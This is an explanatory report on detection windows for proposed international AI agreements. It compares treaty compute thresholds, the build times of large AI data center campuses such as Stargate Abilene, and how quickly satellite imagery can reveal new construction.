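# Detection time for AI agreements: new data centers compared with converted and diverted ones

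## What is a detection window, and what determines its length?

A detection window is the time between when somebody notices a violation of an agreement and when the violation achieves its purpose. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements, none of them adopted so far, that would cap or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, usually with the United States and China among the founding parties. A government that accepted such limits would give up something of value, so it would want to know that a rival who cheats cannot finish before anyone reacts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and the detection window measures how early that warning comes.

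### What an agreement might limit

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this total from FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip or a group of chips can work. Wasil and colleagues expect an agreement to forbid unauthorized training runs, which requires a limit in FLOP, and unauthorized data centers, which requires a limit in FLOP/s or in number of chips. A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which the agreement forbids or regulates an activity.

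Governments have already put training compute thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to notify the government above 10^26 (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Neither rule bans anything, but drafts for international agreements go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward, and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

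*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds of four such proposals: the drafts by Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al., *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
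| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

Koopmanschap and Barten classify the 10^25 figure as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest it more loosely, as the kind of ceiling regulators might start from.

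The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, and xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, according to estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. A run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the draft by Scher and colleagues. The team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system needs, and because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year.

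MIRI acknowledges that this caution makes violations harder to detect. A violator who must assemble 100,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP run is much easier to notice than one who needs 1,000 chips for a 10^24 FLOP run, and MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

### Breakout time, detection delay and the window between them

Two quantities fix the length of the window. Breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, is the time a party needs to complete a violation once it decides to start; call it B. Detection delay, D, is the time between the start of the violation and the moment somebody notices it. The detection window W is what remains:

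W = B − D

If a hypothetical violator needs 20 months to complete a violation and outsiders notice in month 5, the detection window is 15 months. If outsiders don't notice until month 22, the window is −2 months, because the violation was complete two months before they knew of it. When the window is negative, monitoring can help reconstruct what happened but can't give any warning before the violation is complete.

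A positive window can still be too short. Someone has to confirm the finding, since a satellite picture of a large new building does not show what runs inside it, and then governments have to agree on a response and carry it out. If those tasks take time R, the warning is useful only if W > R, or equivalently D + R < B. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a condition of this form for a pause between a leading and a following country. In that case, the violation is a secret advance by the follower, and B is the time the follower needs to match the leader's frozen systems. Gan takes the separation into tasks from a 1989 US government assessment on the START nuclear treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and taking timely countermeasures.

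In Gan's model, B also shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips while they observe the pause, so a party that decides to cheat later starts with more computing power and finishes sooner. With the model's illustrative settings, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. If monitors take ten months to notice a breakout, the window is two months at the start of the pause. If the breakout begins a year later, the same monitors notice it about six weeks after the follower has caught up. Gan's numerical example also sets the response time at zero, which makes the window look longer than it would be in practice.

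D is uncertain too, because discovery depends partly on luck. In Gan's model, discovery happens at random, at a rate that rises with spending on monitoring. Under the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery within a 12-month window is enough to deter cheating, even though the average wait for discovery is then 31 months. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Anyone who fears the consequences of a single successful breakout will therefore want D to be well below B in nearly every case, and will have to pay for more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

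Treaty drafters can also use B to decide how much notice a country should give before it withdraws from an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a facility for them. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. As with a violation, the parties need to be able to act before the building is ready.

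### What an AI data center consists of

Most of the breakout time for a large violation is spent on physical buildings and equipment. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. To exchange data quickly, the chips are packed closely together in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

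Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water circuit. Large machines outside the building or on its roof then release the heat into the air. These are either chillers with rows of fans or evaporative cooling towers. The electricity comes from the public grid through a substation, from on-site generation (often gas turbines), or from both. Diesel generators provide backup power, and the plans for one data center in Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier include 238 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory in a satellite image.

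Each chip needs a fairly fixed amount of power, so an observer who knows either the number of chips or the power they draw can estimate the other. NVIDIA (2024) rates a server with eight H100 chips at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so servers with 100,000 chips draw up to about 128 megawatts. To estimate the power draw of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for network switches and other computing equipment, then by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for other operators to account for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The table applies these factors to clusters of four sizes and also gives their peak speed at the 8-bit precision that most frontier training runs use.

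| H100 chips | Servers alone | Whole site | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 28–33 kW | 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1.7–2.0 MW | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 17–20 MW | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 174–203 MW | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s |

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 50,000 H100s, and the cap of Miotti and colleagues to about 5,000, provided that both count operations at 8-bit precision. Authors round these conversions differently; for example, Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with 10 megawatts. The whole range is small compared with current data centers, which run from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000 in Epoch AI's database.

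The conversion between computing capacity and electrical power also changes over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska held 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of power for computing in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 to 0.44 kilowatts in about two years. If nobody revises it, a limit written in FLOP or H100-equivalents will correspond to a smaller and less conspicuous site each year.

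### Where a violator enters the sequence

A party that starts with nothing has to acquire land, secure a power supply, put up a building, obtain chips, install them, and then run them for as long as the forbidden work takes (for a training run, anything from days to many months). Some of these steps can proceed side by side. A company can order chips and turbines while the walls go up, so breakout time is shorter than the sum of the parts, roughly:

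B ≈ the longest of (land + building), (power) and (chips), + installation + running time

The violator gains nothing by speeding up any strand but the slowest of the three. Building in stages does help, because data centers come into service one building at a time over months or years, and work can start in the first finished hall while construction continues around it.

A violator can also start with an existing building or data center. New construction, which involves every step, means building an AI data center on land that had no suitable building or power supply. Conversion means installing AI chips in a building made for something else, such as a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, which often already has a large electrical connection. Diversion means using a known, already running AI data center for work that the agreement forbids.

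| Step | New construction | Conversion | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | to acquire | in place | in place |
| Power supply | to secure | partly or wholly in place | in place |
| Building and cooling | to build | shell in place, cooling to add | in place |
| Chips | to obtain | to obtain | in place |
| Installation | to do | to do | little or none |
| Forbidden work | to run | to run | to run |

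Skipping steps shortens the window by reducing B. It also tends to shorten the window by increasing D, because the skipped steps (earthworks, new roofs, power lines, and applications to utilities) are the ones outsiders can see most easily.

The start of a violation depends on the rule. If an agreement limits only training runs, building a huge data center doesn't violate it, and an observer who sees the construction learns only about the party's capacity. If the agreement limits data centers themselves, the violation starts with the first work on the site, so outsiders can report it while most of B still lies ahead.

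*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared activity into two tasks: accounting for all the work done in known data centers, and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Detecting diversion is part of the first task. The second task covers both new construction and conversion, since either can produce a hidden site, meaning a data center that its owner never declared and tries to keep unknown.

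Chips are the one physical item that both new construction and conversion require, and some researchers would rather track them than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and several small sites linked together might do the work of one large one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if such tracking worked perfectly, monitors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chips sold before then are harder to account for. By their count, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, and a violator who holds enough of them would spend none of the breakout time acquiring chips.

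## How long does it take to build a large AI data center from nothing?

The fastest large AI campuses on record went from bare ground to a first working building in about 16 months, and reached a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power in a little over two years. Slower ones took about three years to get a first building working. Most of these figures come from satellite images, so they are measured from when crews begin to clear the land. By then the developer has bought the site and usually arranged some of its electricity. That earlier work is also part of the breakout time, but little of it is visible in satellite images.

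### The stages of construction

A developer starts by securing land and power, often at the same time. Power can take longer than all the building work. The average US wait is four years, according to a figure from the property company JLL cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). In Northern Virginia, the time to connect a data center to the grid grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A company that generates its own electricity avoids this queue but must wait for equipment. Combined-cycle turbines, the kind in most large gas power stations, can take seven years to arrive, so some AI developers have bought turbines derived from jet engines, or hundreds of piston engines.

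Once crews start clearing the land, the first structure usually goes up within about six months. At a site planned for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, crews started clearing in late September 2025, were laying foundations by early January, and had begun framing and roofing the first building by late March, according to a copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia published in September 2026. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, crews were still laying foundations after ten months.

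Building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Lovely. The fastest AI projects take much less time. The first shell at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was complete about six months after land clearing began, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

A data center that looks finished from the outside can still be months from operating, because workers have to install and test cooling equipment, generators, racks and network cables. One building at Google's campus in Fort Wayne, Indiana, looked complete from the outside in October 2025, but its last cooling towers were not in place until the following summer. Epoch AI estimates that the building will start operating in December 2026, 14 months after the exterior was finished.

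| Stage | Durations on record | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | no systematic measurements | power arrangement |
| Power arrangement | four years on average for US sites; 13 months to build Abilene's first gas plant | all building work |
| Clearing and foundations | 2–6 months to the first structure, sometimes 10 or more | orders for chips, turbines and cooling |
| Shell and roof | about 3 months at Abilene once steel went up; 18–24 months in most US markets | substation, power plant |
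| Cooling, fitting out and testing | 5–15 months after the shell is complete | construction of the next buildings |
| Growth to full capacity | 8 months to several years after first operation | computing in the finished buildings |

Racks have to wait for a roof, working cooling and power, but almost everything else can overlap.

### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible clearing or building work, which it confirms with satellite images or local permits. It dates first operation to the earliest sign of a live electrical load. Without direct evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still absent by then. The one-gigawatt mark is the date when the site's total power capacity, including cooling, first reaches 1 GW, though construction may continue for years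 afterwards.

The 150-day default looks a little short. Amazon has added buildings in batches at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* allows six to nine months from roof to operation for the later ones. Company statements don't settle these dates, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first group of chips is online.

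Power estimates have a larger error. Epoch AI infers most of them from cooling equipment and estimates that 80% are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a campus that opens a new building every few months, an error of that size can shift the estimated date when it reaches one gigawatt by half a year.

The database also covers only 99 data centers, mostly in the United States, with roughly 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity (Epoch AI's range is 30% to 79%). It is weighted toward large sites, and it includes a planned one only if work has started and completion looks likely. It therefore underrepresents abandoned projects and campuses under 100 MW, a size that a violator might well prefer.

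### Build times site by site

The table covers eleven campuses built largely from the ground up. The one-gigawatt dates come from multiplying Epoch AI's figures for computing power by the overhead factors of 1.2 or 1.4 given earlier, except that the Abilene date uses Epoch AI's separate estimate of 147 MW per building. Entries marked "est." are forecasts, or estimates that no company or image has yet confirmed.

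| Campus | Clearing began | First operation | Months | Site reaches 1 GW | Years from clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | Mar 2026 | 2.1 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | 16 | Nov 2026 (est.) | 2.4 |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | Dec 2026 (est.) | 18 | by Jan 2028 (est.) | 2.6 |
| Goodnight, Texas | May 2025 | Dec 2026 (est.) | 19 | by Oct 2027 (est.) | 2.4 |
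| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Jan 2025 | Nov 2026 (est.) | 22 | by Nov 2027 (est.) | 2.8 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Aug 2025 | Aug 2027 (est.) | 24 | Apr 2028 (est.) | 2.7 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | 0.8–0.9 GW in June 2026 | over 3 |
| Google Fort Wayne, Indiana | Apr 2024 | Dec 2026 (est.) | 32 | June 2028 (est.) | 4.2 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | by May 2028 (est.) | 4.8 |
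| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Dec 2024 | Jan 2028 (est.) | 36 | Jan 2028 (est.) | 3.0 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Apr 2022 | Sept 2025 | 41 | mid-2027 (est.) | about 5 |

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle and Abilene did so, but Microsoft's two campuses did not, as the dates in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* show.

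The choice of start date can change the measured build time as much as the pace of work does. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction at New Carlisle in September 2024, with seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI saw clearing begin in February 2024 and dates the same seven buildings to June 2025. An agreement that forbids data centers would need to specify which of these counts as the start.

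GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported in January that construction took from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), where it is the time to reach 1 GW and includes forecasts for unfinished sites. The low end was xAI's own 12-month projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, which took up to 15 months by the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Without that campus, which began with an existing building, the range on current data is 2.1 to about five years. Epoch AI uses a median of 2 to 2.5 years from clearing the site to reaching 1 GW, though it calls this base rate unproven.

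The same November 2025 announcement listed five campuses likely to pass 1 GW during 2026. All five took longer than forecast. New Carlisle was two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each up to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, still hadn't reached 1 GW in June. Prometheus slipped by more than a year, partly because Epoch AI later learned that six buildings didn't hold the AI chips it had assumed and removed them from its count, according to its *Changelog*. Forecasts based on permits and company plans seem to be too early, so the unfinished sites in the table will probably take longer than the table shows.

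### Stargate Abilene, month by month

Abilene is the best documented of the fast builds. The developer Crusoe is building it for the cloud company Oracle, which owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and the two Cleanview accounts.

| Date | Event | Months since clearing | Computing power in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | – |
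| Sept 2024 | Walls start to go up | 3 | – |
| Dec 2024 | First shell complete; work on a gas plant begins | 6 | – |
| Mar 2025 | Work on Buildings 3 and 4 begins | 9 | – |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks | 12 | – |
| 26 Sept 2025 | Building 1 fully operational | 16 | 103 MW |
| 24 Dec 2025 | Building 2 operational | 19 | 206 MW |
| Jan 2026 | Gas plant complete (360 MW) | 19 | 206 MW |
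| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operational (est.) | 24 | 412 MW |
| 10 Sept 2026 | Oracle reports six buildings delivered | 27 | 618 MW |
| 1 Nov 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operational (est.) | 29 | 824 MW |

Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings. Twelve months after the first walls went up, the company announced that both buildings were running, the fastest build Cleanview has measured. Filling Building 1 with roughly 50,000 chips took about three of those months.

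The later buildings have run behind schedule. Crusoe planned to finish Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026. Epoch AI's best estimate is that they began operating in late May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they were still not online in June. Both trackers are careful, so their disagreement suggests that these dates are uncertain by a few weeks.

Abilene also had a head start, because a 200 MW substation had stood on the site since 2022. Its owners expanded it in 2024, and Epoch AI considers it large enough to run the first two buildings. A second substation, of 1 GW, was still unfinished when Building 1 opened. Without the existing substation, a developer would have needed another source of power. The gas plant took 13 months to build, so on-site generation could in principle have been ready within the same 16 months, provided the turbines arrived on time.

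Building 1 matters much more to a violator than the gigawatt mark, because it alone exceeds every limit on speed or cluster size in the four draft agreements. It holds the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s and has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, while the loosest limit is 10^20 FLOP/s. If the chips averaged 40% of peak speed (an assumption, since real runs vary), a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days and one of 10^27 FLOP about four months. The breakout time for such a violation is therefore roughly 16 to 20 months from land clearing, compared with 29 months for the whole campus.

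### What sets the pace

Power supply most often determines when a finished building can start operating. The clearest example is at Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes twelve large tents in the northern part of the site that looked complete at the end of August 2026 but had no main power supply. Six were waiting for a gas plant due in November. The other six may have to wait for another plant that opens in mid-2028, almost two years after the tents looked complete.

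It is unclear whether on-site generation or grid power is faster. OpenAI's partners chose on-site generation because they expected the grid to be too slow, yet New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, passed 1 GW about eight months before Abilene. On-site plants also brought problems. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment, and in March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked the gas pipeline for another Stargate campus. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. An ordinary shell with grid power costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt.

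Companies have good reason to pay for speed. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the US more than $500 million over its life. Commercial builders are therefore already under strong pressure to finish quickly, and a violator could not shorten build times much simply by spending more. But a government, unlike a company, could move a forbidden project to the front of the grid queue, waive its permits or take power from other users, so the four-year average wait for power is a poor guide to how long a determined state would need.

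Other constraints sometimes determine the build time. Epoch AI expects new power stations at Hyperion to enter service a year before the data center opens. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists financing, equipment purchases and local opposition among the risks to seven Stargate sites in the US. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025 and then redesigned it, for reasons unrelated to construction speed.

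### Tents and prefabricated modules

Meta put up its tents because permanent buildings were taking too long. The tents are weatherproof fabric structures on industrial frames, and factory-made modules supply their power and cooling. Meta left out the backup diesel generators to build faster, accepting a higher risk of outages, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

The structures go up quickly. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of building sites, dates the start of clearing for one Meta tent project to 27 April 2025 and the first structures to 22 June, eight weeks later. SynMax calls it the fastest single project to come online in its 2025 data. In the northern part of Prometheus, clearing began around the start of June 2025. One tent had a complete roof by mid-October, and five did by mid-January 2026.

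Getting the tents into operation took much longer. Epoch AI counts four tents in the southern part of the site, where infrared drone video showed hot roof vents in August 2026, as the first to run AI chips. The first northern group should start running about 18 months after clearing, which is no faster than Abilene's permanent buildings.

Getting power is the slowest part of the build, so a violator that already had it could finish sooner. The first northern roof was complete about four and a half months after clearing, and Epoch AI's standard 150 days for fitting out would bring the total to nine or ten months. No project in these records has built a large AI data center from bare ground that fast, and 150 days may be too few.

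Prefabrication has spread well beyond tents. SynMax says the largest US projects now take no longer to build than smaller ones because of prefabrication, standard designs and tighter control of suppliers. But using tents doesn't guarantee that a company will build quickly. Meta's eleven projects in the same data took longer on average than the industry as a whole.

### Chinese building speeds

Satellite images of two campuses in Inner Mongolia show slower construction than the title of TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'* suggests. The article reports a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China builds data centers very quickly.

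Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months to go from land clearing in October 2023 to its first working building in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That building has 42 MW of computing power. The campus had 170 MW by August 2026, 34 months after clearing, while New Carlisle had passed 1,000 MW in 32 months. Huawei's buildings have each taken about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full use. One lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025 but didn't start operating until May 2026.

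The data center operator VNET has been faster in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates land clearing to March 2024, with a first building of 38 MW operating 15 months later and 221 MW after 20 months. Abilene had 206 MW after 19 months, so the two campuses grew at almost the same pace. But Epoch AI assumes that fitting out takes only three months at Ulanqab, instead of its usual five. With five, the first building would have taken 17 months. The next group of VNET buildings is on course to take about two years.

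In China, chip supply may be a tighter limit than construction. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Horinger has reportedly filled only about three quarters of its rack space.

Two commercial campuses are a small sample, and neither was a state emergency project. They are no evidence that Chinese developers routinely build AI data centers in a few months, but the government might still be able to build a single site that quickly if it gave the project absolute priority.

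### Are build times falling?

The best evidence that build times are getting shorter comes from SynMax, which followed 138 US projects due to open in 2025 and found a median build time five months shorter than its older baseline. They represent 82% of the capacity added that year. SynMax left the extreme cases out of the median, both the data centers built in tents and the projects with the worst delays. It sells forecasts based on these data, and it counts only projects that broke ground. Nearly 600 US projects were once announced as opening in 2026, and SynMax now expects about 200 to open that year.

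Epoch AI's dates also suggest, though less firmly, that building has become faster. The three campuses in the table where clearing began in 2022 or 2023 took 30 to 41 months to reach first operation, while New Carlisle and Abilene, both cleared in 2024, took 16. But slow projects from 2024 and 2025 are still unfinished, so counting only the finished ones makes recent building look faster than it is. Epoch AI does not assume that building will get any faster. It allows 22 months for the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle and two years for the next nine in Wisconsin.

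Reports of widespread delays are about promised dates, so they don't necessarily contradict the trend toward faster construction. A project can miss an unrealistic deadline and still be built faster than its predecessors, and the breakout time depends only on the elapsed months. SynMax data reported by the Financial Times suggested that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex estimated that up to half of planned AI data centers were behind schedule. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes such claims because its own forecast for the data centers that the largest companies build for themselves in North America had moved by only about 1% in six months.

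Faster construction shortens the detection window. Most of the time is saved after clearing starts, on the shell, cooling and power equipment, so outsiders would not notice a site any sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors recognize a forbidden site two months after clearing begins. At Abilene's pace, they would have 14 months before the first building could start operating. If a violator with power already in place matched the nine or ten months that Meta's tents make conceivable, monitors would have seven or eight months.

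## How soon do satellites reveal construction?

Satellite images can show land clearing within days of its start, if someone examines images of the site. Identifying the project as an AI data center and estimating its capacity take much longer, because both depend mainly on cooling equipment that workers install after the roof. Epoch AI's timeline for Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia first lists a finished building 16 months after clearing began, and that building was running less than four months later. Monitors who relied on images alone might have had less than four months of warning, compared with 14 months in the illustration for Abilene.

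### What an analyst can tell at each stage

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists cleared land as the first stage of construction that satellite images show, and cooling and electrical equipment as the last before the data center starts operating.

An analyst can notice construction as soon as the land is cleared. The European Space Agency publishes free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters, which is small enough to show bare ground, new roads and large roofs.

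Analysts usually can't recognize an AI data center in satellite images until its cooling units, backup generators and substation are in place. Before then, the building is a large hall with a flat, pale roof, like many warehouses. According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying such equipment requires a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or better, which means using commercial images.

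| Task | When images alone are usually enough | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing construction | land clearing | about 10 m |
| Recognizing an AI data center | cooling, generators and substation in place | 50 cm or better |
| Estimating capacity | all cooling units in place | 30 cm or better to count small fans |

Other information can help analysts recognize a data center sooner. Epoch AI learned from news reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and matched the buildings to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. This worked because they had a tip and Amazon repeats its designs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, could also show how many rows of racks a hall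 will hold, though it doesn't test the idea.

Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, but Horinger is a partial counterexample. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found far fewer cooling towers in the northern zone than in the other two. Because AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, they concluded that the northern buildings probably hold no powerful AI chips. This method works only after the cooling is installed. Crews cleared all three zones at the same time in October 2023, and an analyst could not have told from the bare shells which ones would hold AI chips.

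### Resolution, revisit time and cloud

For the sites Epoch AI follows, the revisit time (the interval between images of the same place) is about three days for low-resolution images, while high-resolution images are sporadic. Cloud and smoke make some images useless. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but the Federation of American Scientists lists their use on data centers as a subject for future research.

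Frequent images are useful only if the site is large enough to show up in them. The data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, or about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW facility fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, or about 20 pixels. A 12-meter container with 100 H100-equivalents covers less than one pixel.

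A program can find some land clearing in free images without an analyst. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to measure how green the land was before and after construction. Nineteen sites had a detectable break in greenness when building began, and fourteen had lost substantial vegetation. But Janosov started from known data centers, so the result doesn't show how many farms, housing estates and warehouses the same program would flag. Vegetation loss would also be a poor signal in a desert.

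High-resolution images are scarce mainly because they cost money. A recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI had seven images of Horinger by August 2026, almost three years after clearing began, and its timeline of the site has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. A government that suspected a violation could order images far more often, although in a cloudy region it might still have to wait for clear skies.

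### The average delay before somebody notices

A simple formula relates the detection delay to how often a person or a program examines an image of the site. Each examination is a look, and looks may be much less frequent than satellite passes. Let τ be the number of days between looks, and p the chance that any one look reveals the construction.

Construction can start at any moment between two looks, so the next look comes τ/2 days later on average. If each look succeeds with chance p, regardless of what happened at earlier looks, it takes 1/p looks on average to notice the site. All but the first of these add a full interval of τ days:

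mean delay = τ/2 + (1/p − 1)τ = τ(1/p − 1/2)

If satellites image a site every three days and each image has a 10% chance of revealing construction, the mean delay is 3 × (10 − 0.5) = 28.5 days. The table compares this with three other cases. The chances are illustrative assumptions.

| Situation | τ | p | Mean delay | 95% of sites noticed within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known site, half the images spoiled by cloud | 3 days | 0.5 | 4.5 days | 13 days |
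| Frequent looks, weak signal | 3 days | 0.1 | 28.5 days | 85 days |
| Region searched monthly | 30 days | 0.5 | 45 days | 132 days |
| Region searched quarterly | 90 days | 0.5 | 135 days | 396 days |

The last column matters more to anyone who fears a single successful breakout. If satellites look at a site every three days, with a 10% chance of detecting it each time, one site in twenty would still be undetected after almost three months. If a region is searched only four times a year, finding a site could take most of the 16 months that the first building at Abilene took, even if each search found half of the new sites.

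The formula assumes that the looks are independent, but often they aren't. Cloud can last for weeks, so twenty images taken in a rainy season may be no more useful than one. An analyst who mistakes a data center for a warehouse today will probably make the same mistake in three days, because the building will look the same.

Differences between sites also lengthen the average delay. If half of all sites have a 19% chance of discovery per look and the other half have a 1% chance, the average chance is still 10%, but the mean delay rises from 28.5 days to about 156. Almost all of that delay comes from the sites with a 1% chance. A site with no visible sign has p = 0 and will never be discovered this way.

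The chance of success also changes during construction. It is fairly high for noticing a large area of bare earth, but close to zero for recognizing an AI data center until the cooling equipment is visible. The delay for recognition is therefore the time until that equipment arrives plus τ(1/p − 1/2), where p is the chance of success after it arrives.

### Watching a known site and searching a country

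The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since even very large ones can look too generic to recognize. An analyst watching one site can learn something from almost any change between images, while an analyst searching a whole country has to pick out a few data centers from all its other building projects.

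Epoch AI's database supports this view. Its analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, then use images to find the exact location and follow the work. They sometimes find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby, in a business park they were already examining closely.

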